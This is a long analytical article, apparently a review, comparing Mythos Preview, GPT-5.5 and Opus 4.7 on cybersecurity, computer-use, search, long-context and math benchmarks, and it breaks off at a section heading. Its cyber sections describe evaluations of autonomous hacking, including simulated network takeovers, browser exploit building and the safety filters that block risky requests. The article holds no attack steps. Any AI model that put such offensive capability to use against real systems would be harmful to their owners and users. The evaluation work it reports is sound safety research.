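With one try at each task and its normal thinking switched off, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% and Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%. OpenAI also lists GPT-5.4 at 79.0%, so a model already on sale when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview scored only about 4 points lower.

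Chance could explain Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5. Scores this close would suggest that the two were about equally skilled if a better model could have scored clearly higher on the test, but people disagree about whether one could have.

Point Estimate considers CyberGym a good benchmark that is not yet saturated, and calls it the strongest evidence against a large jump in security skills. Mythos Preview's score is almost exactly on the trend set by earlier models. Anthropic had also said that CyberGym reflects a model's ability better than staged hacking challenges do.

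Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, reaches the opposite conclusion. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so the highest achievable score is about 95%. Epoch AI suspects that the true maximum is lower, because the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. When any crash is accepted, leading models succeed on more than 95% of tasks.

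If that is true of Mythos Preview, about 12 of the 17 points it lost were for crashing the program through the wrong flaw. Reproducing a particular flaw can be harder than causing any crash, so some of those failures may reflect a real limit in its ability. But many may only reflect how the model interpreted its instructions, in which case a model much better at hacking would score only slightly higher on this test.

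### Why Opus 4.7 scored lower

Opus 4.7 scored 10 points below Mythos Preview and 6 below GPT-5.4. Anthropic says that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", which means trying to make the model worse at hacking without making it worse at everything else. Anthropic wanted to test new safeguards on a less capable model before any wider release of a model like Mythos Preview.

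The effect is visible only because Anthropic re-scored Opus 4.6 at the same time. Opus 4.7 scored 6 points above Opus 4.6's old score but slightly below its new one of 73.8%. That shortfall is about 11 tasks and could easily be chance. But Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 by 10.9 points on SWE-bench Pro, and a model that gets much better at repairing software would normally get better at reproducing software flaws too.

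Results on other tests are mixed. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that both models scored 96% on Cybench, a nearly saturated set of hacking challenges. On a test of building attacks on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.7 fully succeeded in 1.2% of attempts (three) and Opus 4.6 in 0.8% (two), but Opus 4.7 partly succeeded much more often. Anthropic has not published a score for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall was deliberate.

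Opus 4.7 would also score far below 73.1% for an ordinary customer, because Anthropic measured that score with the filters that block risky requests turned off. With them on, the score fell to 7.1% in Anthropic's later tests. Security professionals can apply for an exemption. OpenAI also filters risky requests to GPT-5.5 and gives vetted defenders looser access. The comparisons here therefore show what the models could do, which may be much more than most users could get them to do.

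### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested both models itself, which removes much of the difference between the two companies' testing setups. It uses two kinds of test.

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these challenges before April 2025. OpenAI gives AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 as 66.7%, plus or minus 15.9 points.

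OpenAI's percentages are consistent with a set of 21 expert challenges, so the gap of about 6 points would be one or two challenges. With five attempts at each challenge, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of them at least once, the best result the institute had recorded. The institute ranked GPT-5.5 first overall on its capture-the-flag challenges but noted that the difference was within the margin of error.

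A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to take over from start to finish. The institute's range called "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. Opus 4.6, an older public model, averaged 16 steps, but its best attempt reached step 28, according to Point Estimate.

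OpenAI reported one completion in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 when it launched the model, Point Estimate gives two, and AISI's May 2026 update, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives three. New runs or a slightly different version of the model could explain the differences. With only 10 attempts, none of these counts is clearly different from Mythos Preview's three.

The May update also covers a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better:

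| Test | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert challenges, single attempts | 73% | – | 66.7% |
| "The Last Ones", attempts completed | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 to 3 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower", attempts completed | 0 | 3 of 10 | 0 |

"Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. The early version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the network's office computers and did not reach the industrial equipment.

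According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave its partners the newer version on 7 April. The institute had first tested an unfinished model, so people who compared that result with GPT-5.5's were underrating the version the partners had. Anthropic disclosed in its system card that outside testers had received an "early snapshot", but this was easy to miss.

The newer version's lead could still be partly luck. If the two models were equally good, a gap as large as 6 completions to 3 would occur more than a third of the time, one as large as 3 to 0 about a fifth of the time, and a lead of six completions or more across both networks about 7% of the time. The results favour Mythos Preview, but 10 attempts per network are too few to be sure it was ahead.

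The institute also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the best models' time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend.

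However, this measure can't distinguish the two models. Only six of the institute's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Even with a low token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under that limit, and the sixth every time once the institute removed the limit.

The institute's simulated networks have no defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 would succeed against a well-defended system. Tests on defended networks might have shown a difference between the two models that these tests did not.

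### The case that the models were level

Point Estimate wrote in May, before the institute's update, and combined the available security tests into one estimate for each model. For each benchmark it took the best scores before Mythos Preview and fitted a trend of the form

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* + *b* × time

where *p* is the share of tasks solved. This form allows for the way scores rise slowly near 0% and 100% and faster in between. A model is one month ahead of trend if the line would have reached its score a month after its release. Point Estimate refitted the lines many times on resampled data and took the median across benchmarks each time.

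Mythos Preview was an estimated 0.75 months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. At the optimistic end of the range, the estimates were 2.6 and 4.8 months. The two models did not have scores on all the same benchmarks, so these estimates don't show that GPT-5.5 was better at hacking. They suggest that neither model was a dramatic break with earlier progress, as far as those benchmarks could measure it.

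One of the benchmarks, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, tests defence instead of attack. The model reads reports about real threats and writes rules for spotting the same activity in a computer system's records, and it is scored on how well the rules work. Mythos Preview's result was almost exactly on trend. Epoch AI lists this as another test of the early version, so the released model may have done better.

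CyScenarioBench provides a more direct comparison. The benchmark, made by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several AI developers, requires a model to complete long attack scenarios without help. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs according to Anthropic's figures, and GPT-5.5 in 26% according to OpenAI's. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that results from different developers are comparable.

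CyScenarioBench is probably the best evidence that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at carrying out a whole attack. Their scores were 3 points apart, which means little on a test with only 11 scenarios. Both scores were far from 100%, so the gap isn't small because the test was too easy. The two models were also much closer to each other than to the next best, Opus 4.8, which scored 16.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 9%.

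GPT-5.5 was also cheaper. The institute gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its networks, but Mythos Preview's tokens cost four to five times as much. Point Estimate argues that GPT-5.5 might do much better than Mythos Preview on the same budget. Price matters to a defender choosing between them and to anyone worried about attackers, but it doesn't show which model was more skilled.

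### What the standard tests leave out

In April, Anthropic was concerned about undiscovered flaws in software that people use every day. CyberGym uses flaws that developers have already fixed, and capture-the-flag challenges use flaws that somebody planted. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes both kinds of test as too narrow for models like Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

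In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, responds to critics who called his video about the model alarmist. He put the chance that they were right at "50/50", but similarly argued that the benchmarks they cited weren't designed to capture what was impressive about Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's Firefox test comes closer to real attacks. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in version 148. The test gives a model 50 groups of crashes from that search. The model has to pick a promising one and use it to make Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs on web pages, carry out commands the model chooses. Partial control earns half marks. Each model gets five attempts per group, or 250 in all.

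The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8:

| Model | Full exploit | At least partial control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 70.8 | 86.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8 | 68.8 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.2 | 35.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 8.8 |

Mythos Preview was 18 points ahead of Opus 4.8, a later model, at gaining partial control, and it was eight times as likely to gain full control. A benchmark that only requires a crash, like CyberGym, would not measure most of this difference.

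Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used the same two flaws, whichever crashes it started from, so the result is less broad than 250 attempts might suggest. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview was still ahead of the other Claude models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and unreliably. Anthropic ran the test without several of Firefox's usual defences, so a successful attempt would not by itself have compromised a real user.

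Neither company has published a GPT-5.5 score on this test. The results show a large improvement from one Claude model to another, but they aren't evidence about OpenAI's models. Opus 4.7 is a poor substitute for GPT-5.5 because Anthropic had tried to weaken its cybersecurity abilities and it scored well below GPT-5.5 on CyberGym.

OpenAI ran a comparable test in which GPT-5.5 searched for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, for days at a time. GPT-5.5 found credible flaws and sometimes gained partial control, but it never produced a complete working attack. Partly for that reason, OpenAI rated its cybersecurity capability "High" but not "Critical". OpenAI said the model's main weakness was judging which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into something useful, which Mythos Preview did reliably in the Firefox test.

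OpenAI's targets had their normal protections in place, unlike Anthropic's, so the comparison is unfair to GPT-5.5. Still, both companies' results are consistent with the models differing mainly in how well they could build attacks.

### Was it better at finding unknown flaws?

If Mythos Preview found unknown flaws as readily as Anthropic reported, public records should show it. Epoch AI looked at the records for 21 organisations, including users of the model. These organisations recorded 2.4 times as many serious flaws in April as in a typical month of 2025, and 3.6 times as many in May.

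The rise in the number of flaws found may be due more to spending than to the models' skill. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in free usage, and OpenAI had its own programme for defenders. If companies had spent as much searching with an older model, they might also have found many more flaws. For example, the older Opus 4.6 had discovered the flaws used in the Firefox test.

Reports from individual projects are mixed. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no entirely new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but its praise also covered OpenAI's models. Both companies received free usage from Anthropic, so they weren't neutral.

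The least impressive result came from curl, a data-transfer program that is among the most heavily checked software in the world. Its developers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This was a hard test for any model because a thoroughly searched program has few flaws left, but a model that was a very large advance should have found more.

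The startup AISLE also claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This suggests that cheaper models could have found some of them, but it is limited evidence, because recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it.

In an internal Anthropic test, a model searches fully updated software for flaws without hints and earns more marks the further it gets towards an attack. The test is based on OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for checking open-source programs. Mythos Preview earned at least some marks on 76.7% of about 830 targets and full marks on 12. Neither Opus 4.7 nor Opus 4.8 earned full marks on any target.

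The size of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 at finding any flaw in a target is uncertain. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 says the model failed on 61.5% of targets, which would make the lead 38 percentage points. Epoch AI, using a later Anthropic card, reports that it succeeded on 61.5%, which would make the lead 15 points. Neither account includes GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Its advantage may have been in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Building a working attack is a good way to check that a suspected flaw is real, so skill at building attacks helps a model rule out false alarms. That could matter a great deal to a small team of maintainers, who would otherwise have to check each report by hand.

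### Which reading fits the evidence?

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model on the same scale. Using this index, Epoch AI estimated that the released version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in security skills and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. The 90% ranges, 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5, are wide and overlap.

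Point Estimate's figure for Mythos Preview was less than one month. Much of the disagreement comes from timing. The institute's and Microsoft's results were for the early version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI agrees was very close to GPT-5.5. Point Estimate also had few tests hard enough to show a large lead. By June there were two new ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into an attack.

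ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and awards up to 16 marks for each. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview averaged 9.9 marks and Opus 4.7 averaged 3.7, with both models using the same harness and receiving reminders to keep working. Mythos Preview's score was therefore 2.7 times as high as Opus 4.7's, compared with only 1.14 times on CyberGym. ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, V8 and other programs.

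Epoch AI's estimate is more convincing for the version of Mythos Preview that partners used, because it is based on that version and includes tests hard enough for a strong model to stand out. But the 7-month figure is approximate, because Epoch AI had to guess the highest achievable score on some benchmarks, such as 95% on CyberGym and 65% on ExploitGym, although it says the ExploitGym guess made little difference. Another test that raised Mythos Preview's position, on flaws in programs that handle money on the Ethereum network, was Anthropic's own.

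Mythos Preview's lead may also cover a narrower range of tasks than a single index suggests. ExploitBench, part of ExploitGym and the test on Firefox's JavaScript engine all involve attacking the same kind of browser software. On CyScenarioBench, which covers whole attacks, Mythos Preview was only 3 points ahead of GPT-5.5, and its lead on the institute's networks could still be due to chance. It was probably much better than GPT-5.5 at the difficult technical step of building an exploit, and at most somewhat better at the rest of an attack.

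## How do the models compare at using a computer, searching the web and reading long inputs?

In April the three models were nearly level at using a computer and answering science questions, and Mythos Preview was slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 at searching the web. Anthropic later fixed a fault in its own computer-use test, and Mythos Preview then scored almost 7 points higher than GPT-5.5. Its lead on very long inputs is even larger, but the size of that lead wasn't clear from the April scores because the two companies grouped the inputs differently.

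### Using a computer

The everyday tasks in OSWorld-Verified run on a live computer with Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. The model looks at the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard, taking up to 100 steps per task. Anthropic counts only the first attempt at each task.

The three April scores range from 78.0% for Opus 4.7 to 79.6% for Mythos Preview, a gap of about six tasks that could easily be due to chance.

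When Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it announced that it had been underreporting its models' results on this test. It had fixed a zoom tool bug in its setup that appeared when a model sent several actions together, and had raised the limit on how much a model could write in one turn from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. It then reran older models, including Opus 4.7. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's new score in June, in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

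| Model | April score (%) | Revised score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 79.6 | 85.4 |
| Opus 4.7 | 78.0 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | – |

A faulty zoom tool can plausibly lower a model's score by several points. ScreenSpot-Pro, a related benchmark, tests whether a model can find a particular button or menu in a detailed screenshot, where the target covers less than 0.1% of the screen on average. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 79.5% from the image alone and 92.8% when it could also run code to crop the image.

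The new scores barely change the comparison between the two Claude models. Both gained about 5 points, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 grew from 1.6 points to 2.6, which is only about one standard error. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 grew from 0.9 points to 6.7, or 2.4 standard errors. Opus 4.7 went from 0.7 points behind GPT-5.5 to 4.1 points ahead, but that lead could be due to chance.

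However, GPT-5.5's score is still the one OpenAI published in April. If OpenAI's setup had no similar fault, the revised scores are the fairer comparison. But only one of Anthropic's two changes corrected an error. The other let the Claude models think longer before each action, and OpenAI didn't publish the limit it used for GPT-5.5 in the launch post. Anthropic doesn't say how much each change added. Mythos Preview was probably better than GPT-5.5 at using a computer, though perhaps by less than 6.7 points.

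Readers can easily confuse the two sets of scores. In June, the trade magazine R&D World listed Mythos Preview at 85.4 and GPT-5.5 at 78.7. It pointed to a note on harness changes but cited the April system card as the source of the Mythos Preview scores. That card lists 79.6, not 85.4.

The strongest models may also be close to the highest achievable score on this benchmark, in which case their scores would understate any differences between them. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both scored 85.0% under the revised setup, slightly below the older Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%.

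### Searching the web

On BrowseComp's 1,266 web-search questions, Mythos Preview scored 86.9%, GPT-5.5 84.4% and Opus 4.7 79.3%. GPT-5.5 Pro beat all three with 90.1%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was already on sale, scored 85.9%, 1 point below Mythos Preview and the highest of any public model except GPT-5.5 Pro.

By the formula used earlier, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 1.8 standard errors and trails GPT-5.5 Pro by 2.5. It leads Opus 4.7 by about five standard errors, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

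Anthropic let Mythos Preview search, open pages and run code at max effort, with up to 3 million tokens per question. The model used 226,000 on average, while Opus 4.6 used 1.11 million to score 83.7%. Mythos Preview's tokens cost five times as much, so a question would have cost a customer about the same on either model if both used input and output tokens in similar proportions.

#### Did Mythos Preview already know the answers?

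Some BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the web, and Anthropic thinks they probably ended up in its models' training data. To estimate how many, it gave Mythos Preview the questions with no tools and with thinking switched off, and the model got 24.0% right. Under those conditions, a model should nearly always fail unless it remembers the answer or can work it out from facts it knows.

The model worked out some of those answers rather than recalling them. It can still reason in its written reply when its separate thinking is off, and some replies ran to more than 5,000 tokens as it went through the possibilities. Only 15.1% of the shorter replies were correct. Anthropic considers this figure a better upper limit on memorisation, because a model can give a memorised answer without writing at length.

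If Mythos Preview had memorised the answers to 15.1% of the questions and got those right in the full test, it would have answered 84.6% of the remaining questions correctly. Memorisation would then have added 2.3 points to its score, almost as much as its lead over GPT-5.5. With the 24.0% figure, its score on the remaining questions would be 82.8%, still above Opus 4.7's score on the whole benchmark.

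OpenAI published no such check for GPT-5.5, which may have memorised just as many answers. The 2.5-point gap is therefore weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better at searching.

#### The revised scores

Anthropic re-ran BrowseComp for its May system card. It improved the list of blocked sites, let every model condense its work at 200,000 tokens, and used adaptive thinking throughout, in which the model adjusts how much it thinks. Opus 4.7's score rose from 79.3% to 79.8%. In its June card, Anthropic listed Mythos Preview at 87.9%, up from 86.9%. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase there, but the same changes probably account for it.

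Both scores rose slightly with the better blocklist, which is weak evidence that the models had not often been looking up leaked answers during the test, although the other changes may have hidden a drop. With the new figure, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 3.5 points, and GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over Mythos Preview shrinks to 2.2 points.

GPT-5.5 Pro's win may come more from its extra parallel computation than from the underlying model. Anthropic later tried a comparable method, in which several copies of a model work on one question. In the most successful arrangement for Mythos 5, a lead copy creates helpers, gives each one instructions and keeps searching while they work. Anthropic reports that this raised Mythos 5 from 88.0% to 93.3%, and that a similar arrangement raised Opus 4.8 from 84.3% to 88.5%. Mythos Preview has no published score of this kind, but a gain of 4 or 5 points would have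 put it at about 92% or 93%, above GPT-5.5 Pro.

The 93.3% score also casts doubt on Anthropic's judgment in April that BrowseComp was close to saturation with its search tools, because Mythos Preview still had at least 6 points to gain.

Opus 4.7 scored lower than Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp but higher on DeepSearchQA, so its low BrowseComp score doesn't seem to reflect a general weakness at search. DeepSearchQA has 900 research questions that require a complete list of answers. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 got 79.8% of them fully right, compared with 77.3% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview got 86.9%. Its lead over Opus 4.7 was similar on both tests, at about 7 points on DeepSearchQA and about 8 on BrowseComp.

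### Science questions near the ceiling

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. On average, Mythos Preview answered 187.2 correctly, Opus 4.7 answered 186.5 and GPT-5.5 answered 185.3, so the highest and lowest scores differ by less than two questions.

OpenAI must have averaged several runs on this test, unless it left some questions out. It reports 93.6%, which a single run on all 198 questions can't produce, because 185 correct answers would give 93.4% and 186 would give 93.9%.

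Better models have stopped scoring higher on this benchmark, which is the best evidence that it is saturated. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 on most other tests but scored 93.6% on this one, 0.6 points below Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 scored 94.1%, slightly below Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic called the benchmark saturated and said it planned to stop reporting it for future models.

On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, which leaves much more room, the same three models were up to 15 points apart.

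### Reading very long inputs

GraphWalks tests whether a model can reason over an input as long as several books. The input describes a directed graph, a network of points joined by one-way links, in which each point has a meaningless code for a name. General knowledge is no help, and a model that overlooks one link may get the answer wrong. The benchmark has two kinds of task:

- In a breadth-first search (BFS), the model starts from a given point and finds every point a certain number of steps away.
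- In a parents task, it finds every point that links directly to a given one.

Each answer is a list, and a model can earn partial credit. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's list that is correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct answer has ten points and a model lists eight, of which six are right. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 score is 67%.

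#### Why the April scores don't match

The long version of each task has 100 problems with inputs of about 256,000 tokens (256K) and 100 with about a million (1M). In April Anthropic reported a combined BFS score of 80.0% for Mythos Preview across both lengths. OpenAI reported the lengths separately, and GPT-5.5 scored 73.7% at 256K and 45.4% at 1M. Because Mythos Preview's score covers both lengths equally, comparing it with GPT-5.5's 256K score understates Mythos Preview's lead, and comparing it with the 1M score overstates it.

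Buntz compared 80.0% with 45.4%. He called the comparison soft and explained the different grouping in a note, but still counted it among Mythos Preview's six clear leads.

OpenAI's table contains a similar mismatch. Its row for BFS at 1M lists 41.2% for Opus 4.6 because OpenAI had no score for Opus 4.7. That number comes from Anthropic's February system card, where a row labelled "1M" pools both lengths. When Anthropic separated the lengths in May, Opus 4.6's score on the million-token problems alone was 16.3%.

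The mistake made OpenAI's own model look worse. GPT-5.5 appeared to beat Opus 4.6 by 4 points on BFS at 1M, but the true gap was 29 points. On the parents task at the same length, OpenAI listed 72.0% for Opus 4.6 and 58.5% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6 scored 48.6% on those problems alone, about 10 points below GPT-5.5.

#### The scores by length

Anthropic's later cards allow a comparison at each length. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

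| Task and length | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFS, 256K | 85.7 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| BFS, 1M | 74.3 | 40.3 | 45.4 |
| Parents, 256K | 99.9 | 93.6 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1M | 95.5 | 56.6 | 58.5 |

Mythos Preview leads both public models on every row, by 6 to 12 points at 256K and by 29 to 39 points at 1M. The public models lose much of their accuracy at 1M, while Mythos Preview loses 11 points on one task and 4 on the other. Opus 4.7 is slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 at 256K and slightly behind at 1M. Mythos Preview's two BFS scores average exactly 80.0%, the same as its April score.

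The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on BFS at 1M is 28.9 points, more than four times its standard error. That standard error is at most 6.6 points, even with only 100 problems per row.

Differences in scoring are a more serious concern. On many problems no point qualifies, so the correct answer is an empty list. The benchmark's published scoring code gives that answer 0, but Anthropic changed this to full marks. Anthropic also reworded the BFS task, which didn't make clear whether a model should list only the points exactly a given number of steps away or the closer ones too. OpenAI doesn't say in its launch post whether it made either change.

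If OpenAI kept the original scoring, GPT-5.5 scored zero on every problem with an empty answer. It scored 90.1% on the parents task at 256K, so at most about 10% of those problems could have had empty answers. If the share is similar at 1M, the scoring rule explains no more than about 10 points of Mythos Preview's 37-point lead there. The argument is much weaker for BFS, because GPT-5.5 lost 26 points at 256K and up to about 26% of those problems could have had empty answers. The parents task is therefore stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was better at reading long inputs.

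Few customers could have tested the results on the million-token problems themselves. These problems exceed the input limit on Anthropic's public service, and Anthropic ran them with an internal setting.

The lead may not carry over to other kinds of long input. In another test, MRCR, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the second or fourth poem on a topic. On inputs of roughly half a million to a million tokens, OpenAI reports 74.0% for GPT-5.5 and 32.2% for Opus 4.7, although the two models scored within 6 points of each other on GraphWalks at 1M tokens. The older Opus 4.6 scored 76% to 78% on MRCR, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's April results table for Mythos Preview doesn't include MRCR.

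### Tests that only one side reported

Several well-known tests have a score for Mythos Preview or for GPT-5.5, but not for both:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USAMO 2026 | 97.6 | 69.3 | – |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 | – | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| FrontierMath, tier 4 | – | 22.9 | 35.4 |
| GDPval | – | 80.3 | 84.9 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | – | 75.8 | 85.0 |

GPT-5.5 scores higher than Opus 4.7 in all four rows that include a GPT-5.5 score, so comparing only the tests with scores for all three models omits some of GPT-5.5's best results.

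**USAMO 2026.** The USA Mathematical Olympiad requires written proofs. The 2026 contest took place in March, after Anthropic finished collecting Mythos Preview's training data, so the model can't have memorised the solutions. Anthropic had it try each problem ten times. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the proofs, three models marked them, and the lowest mark counted.

Two of the judges were Anthropic models, and one of those was Mythos Preview itself. Under the scoring rule, no proof can get a higher mark than Gemini gave it, which protects against a lenient judge. Gemini found no faults in 58 of the 60 proofs. GPT-5.5 has no score, but its gap to Mythos Preview is probably small, since the older GPT-5.4 had already scored 95.2%. Mythos Preview scored 28 points higher than Opus 4.7, though Anthropic seems to have run Opus 4.7 at high effort and Mythos Preview at max.

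Mythos Preview's near-perfect score on a school contest doesn't show how it would have done on FrontierMath, which is much harder. Later results on other advanced tests are mixed. On ArxivMath, a set of 71 problems from recent research papers, Anthropic lists Mythos Preview at 68.7%, GPT-5.5 at 71.5% and Opus 4.8 at 71.8%. Mythos Preview trails GPT-5.5 by only two problems, but this is one of the few tests on which GPT-5.5 scores higher. On RiemannBench, which has 25 unpublished problems, Mythos Preview scored 43% and Opus 4.8 scored 34%. GPT-5.5 has no RiemannBench score.

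**GDPval.** This OpenAI benchmark covers professional work in 44 occupations, and the score is the share of tasks on which the model's work wins or ties. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 4.6 points. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, which compares models' outputs in blind pairs and gives each model a chess-style rating. Anthropic quotes ratings of 1769 for GPT-5.5 and 1753 for Opus 4.7, which would mean GPT-5.5 wins only about 52% of their comparisons.

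Mythos Preview has no score on either version. Its successor, Fable 5, had a rating of 1932 in June, enough to win about 72% of its contests with GPT-5.5. On HealthBench Professional, a narrower test of professional work with 525 conversations written by physicians, Anthropic reports 64.7% for Mythos Preview and 51.8% for GPT-5.5. An AI model grades the answers, and in May Anthropic used its own Sonnet 4.6.

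Each **ARC-AGI-2** puzzle shows two or three pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, runs the models itself on puzzles it keeps private, according to Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6. A score for Mythos Preview would have been especially useful, because memorised answers or a developer's own harness could not easily have inflated it.

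## How far ahead was Mythos Preview overall?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it was probably one or two months ahead of the trend for the best models from all developers. It was five to seven months ahead of the trend for Anthropic's own models. Both estimates come from indices that combine many benchmarks into one number, and they differ mostly because Anthropic's earlier models had trailed the best models.

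Models that anyone could pay to use passed Mythos Preview on two tests within 16 days, and on SWE-bench Pro after two months.

### Combining many benchmarks into one number

A simple average is misleading when models have taken different tests, because a model that took only hard tests would look worse than one that took only easy ones. Exam designers face the same problem when candidates take different exams, and they solve it with item response theory, which estimates candidates' ability and questions' difficulty together on one scale.

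Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to AI models with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* controls how steeply the score rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 150, a hard one has a difficulty of 160, and *a* is 0.2 for both. One model scores 80% on the easy test, which gives it an ability of 156.9. Another scores 50% on the hard test, which gives it an ability of 160. The second model's ability is about 3 points higher, even though its score is lower and the two models took different tests.

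A program estimates the difficulties from the scores of other models that were run on both tests. It searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

The method works badly for a model that is too good for the available tests. On the easy test above, a rise from 50% to 52% adds 0.4 points to a model's estimated ability, but a rise from 95% to 97% adds 2.7. A little luck or a few faulty questions can therefore greatly change the estimate for a top model.

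An overall score also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. An index with many coding tests would therefore favour Claude models.

### Anthropic's own index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated index based on this method, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic introduced its own version, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

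To see whether progress had sped up, Anthropic took the Claude models that had each set a new company record and drew one straight line through the earlier scores and another through the later ones. The second line rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as the first, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break between them.

The range is wide because the lines are based on only a few models and Mythos Preview's score was uncertain. The score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and described the resulting error bars as "quite large". It also warned that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker.

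A method like this can also find an acceleration where none exists. When Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated data in which progress was steady, it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Anthropic used different data, so its error rate may be lower, but in April the case for an acceleration depended heavily on one model.

Later models strengthened that case. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, sent staff to work at Anthropic from August to October and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates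 from 1.1 to 2.9.

### The comparison with all developers

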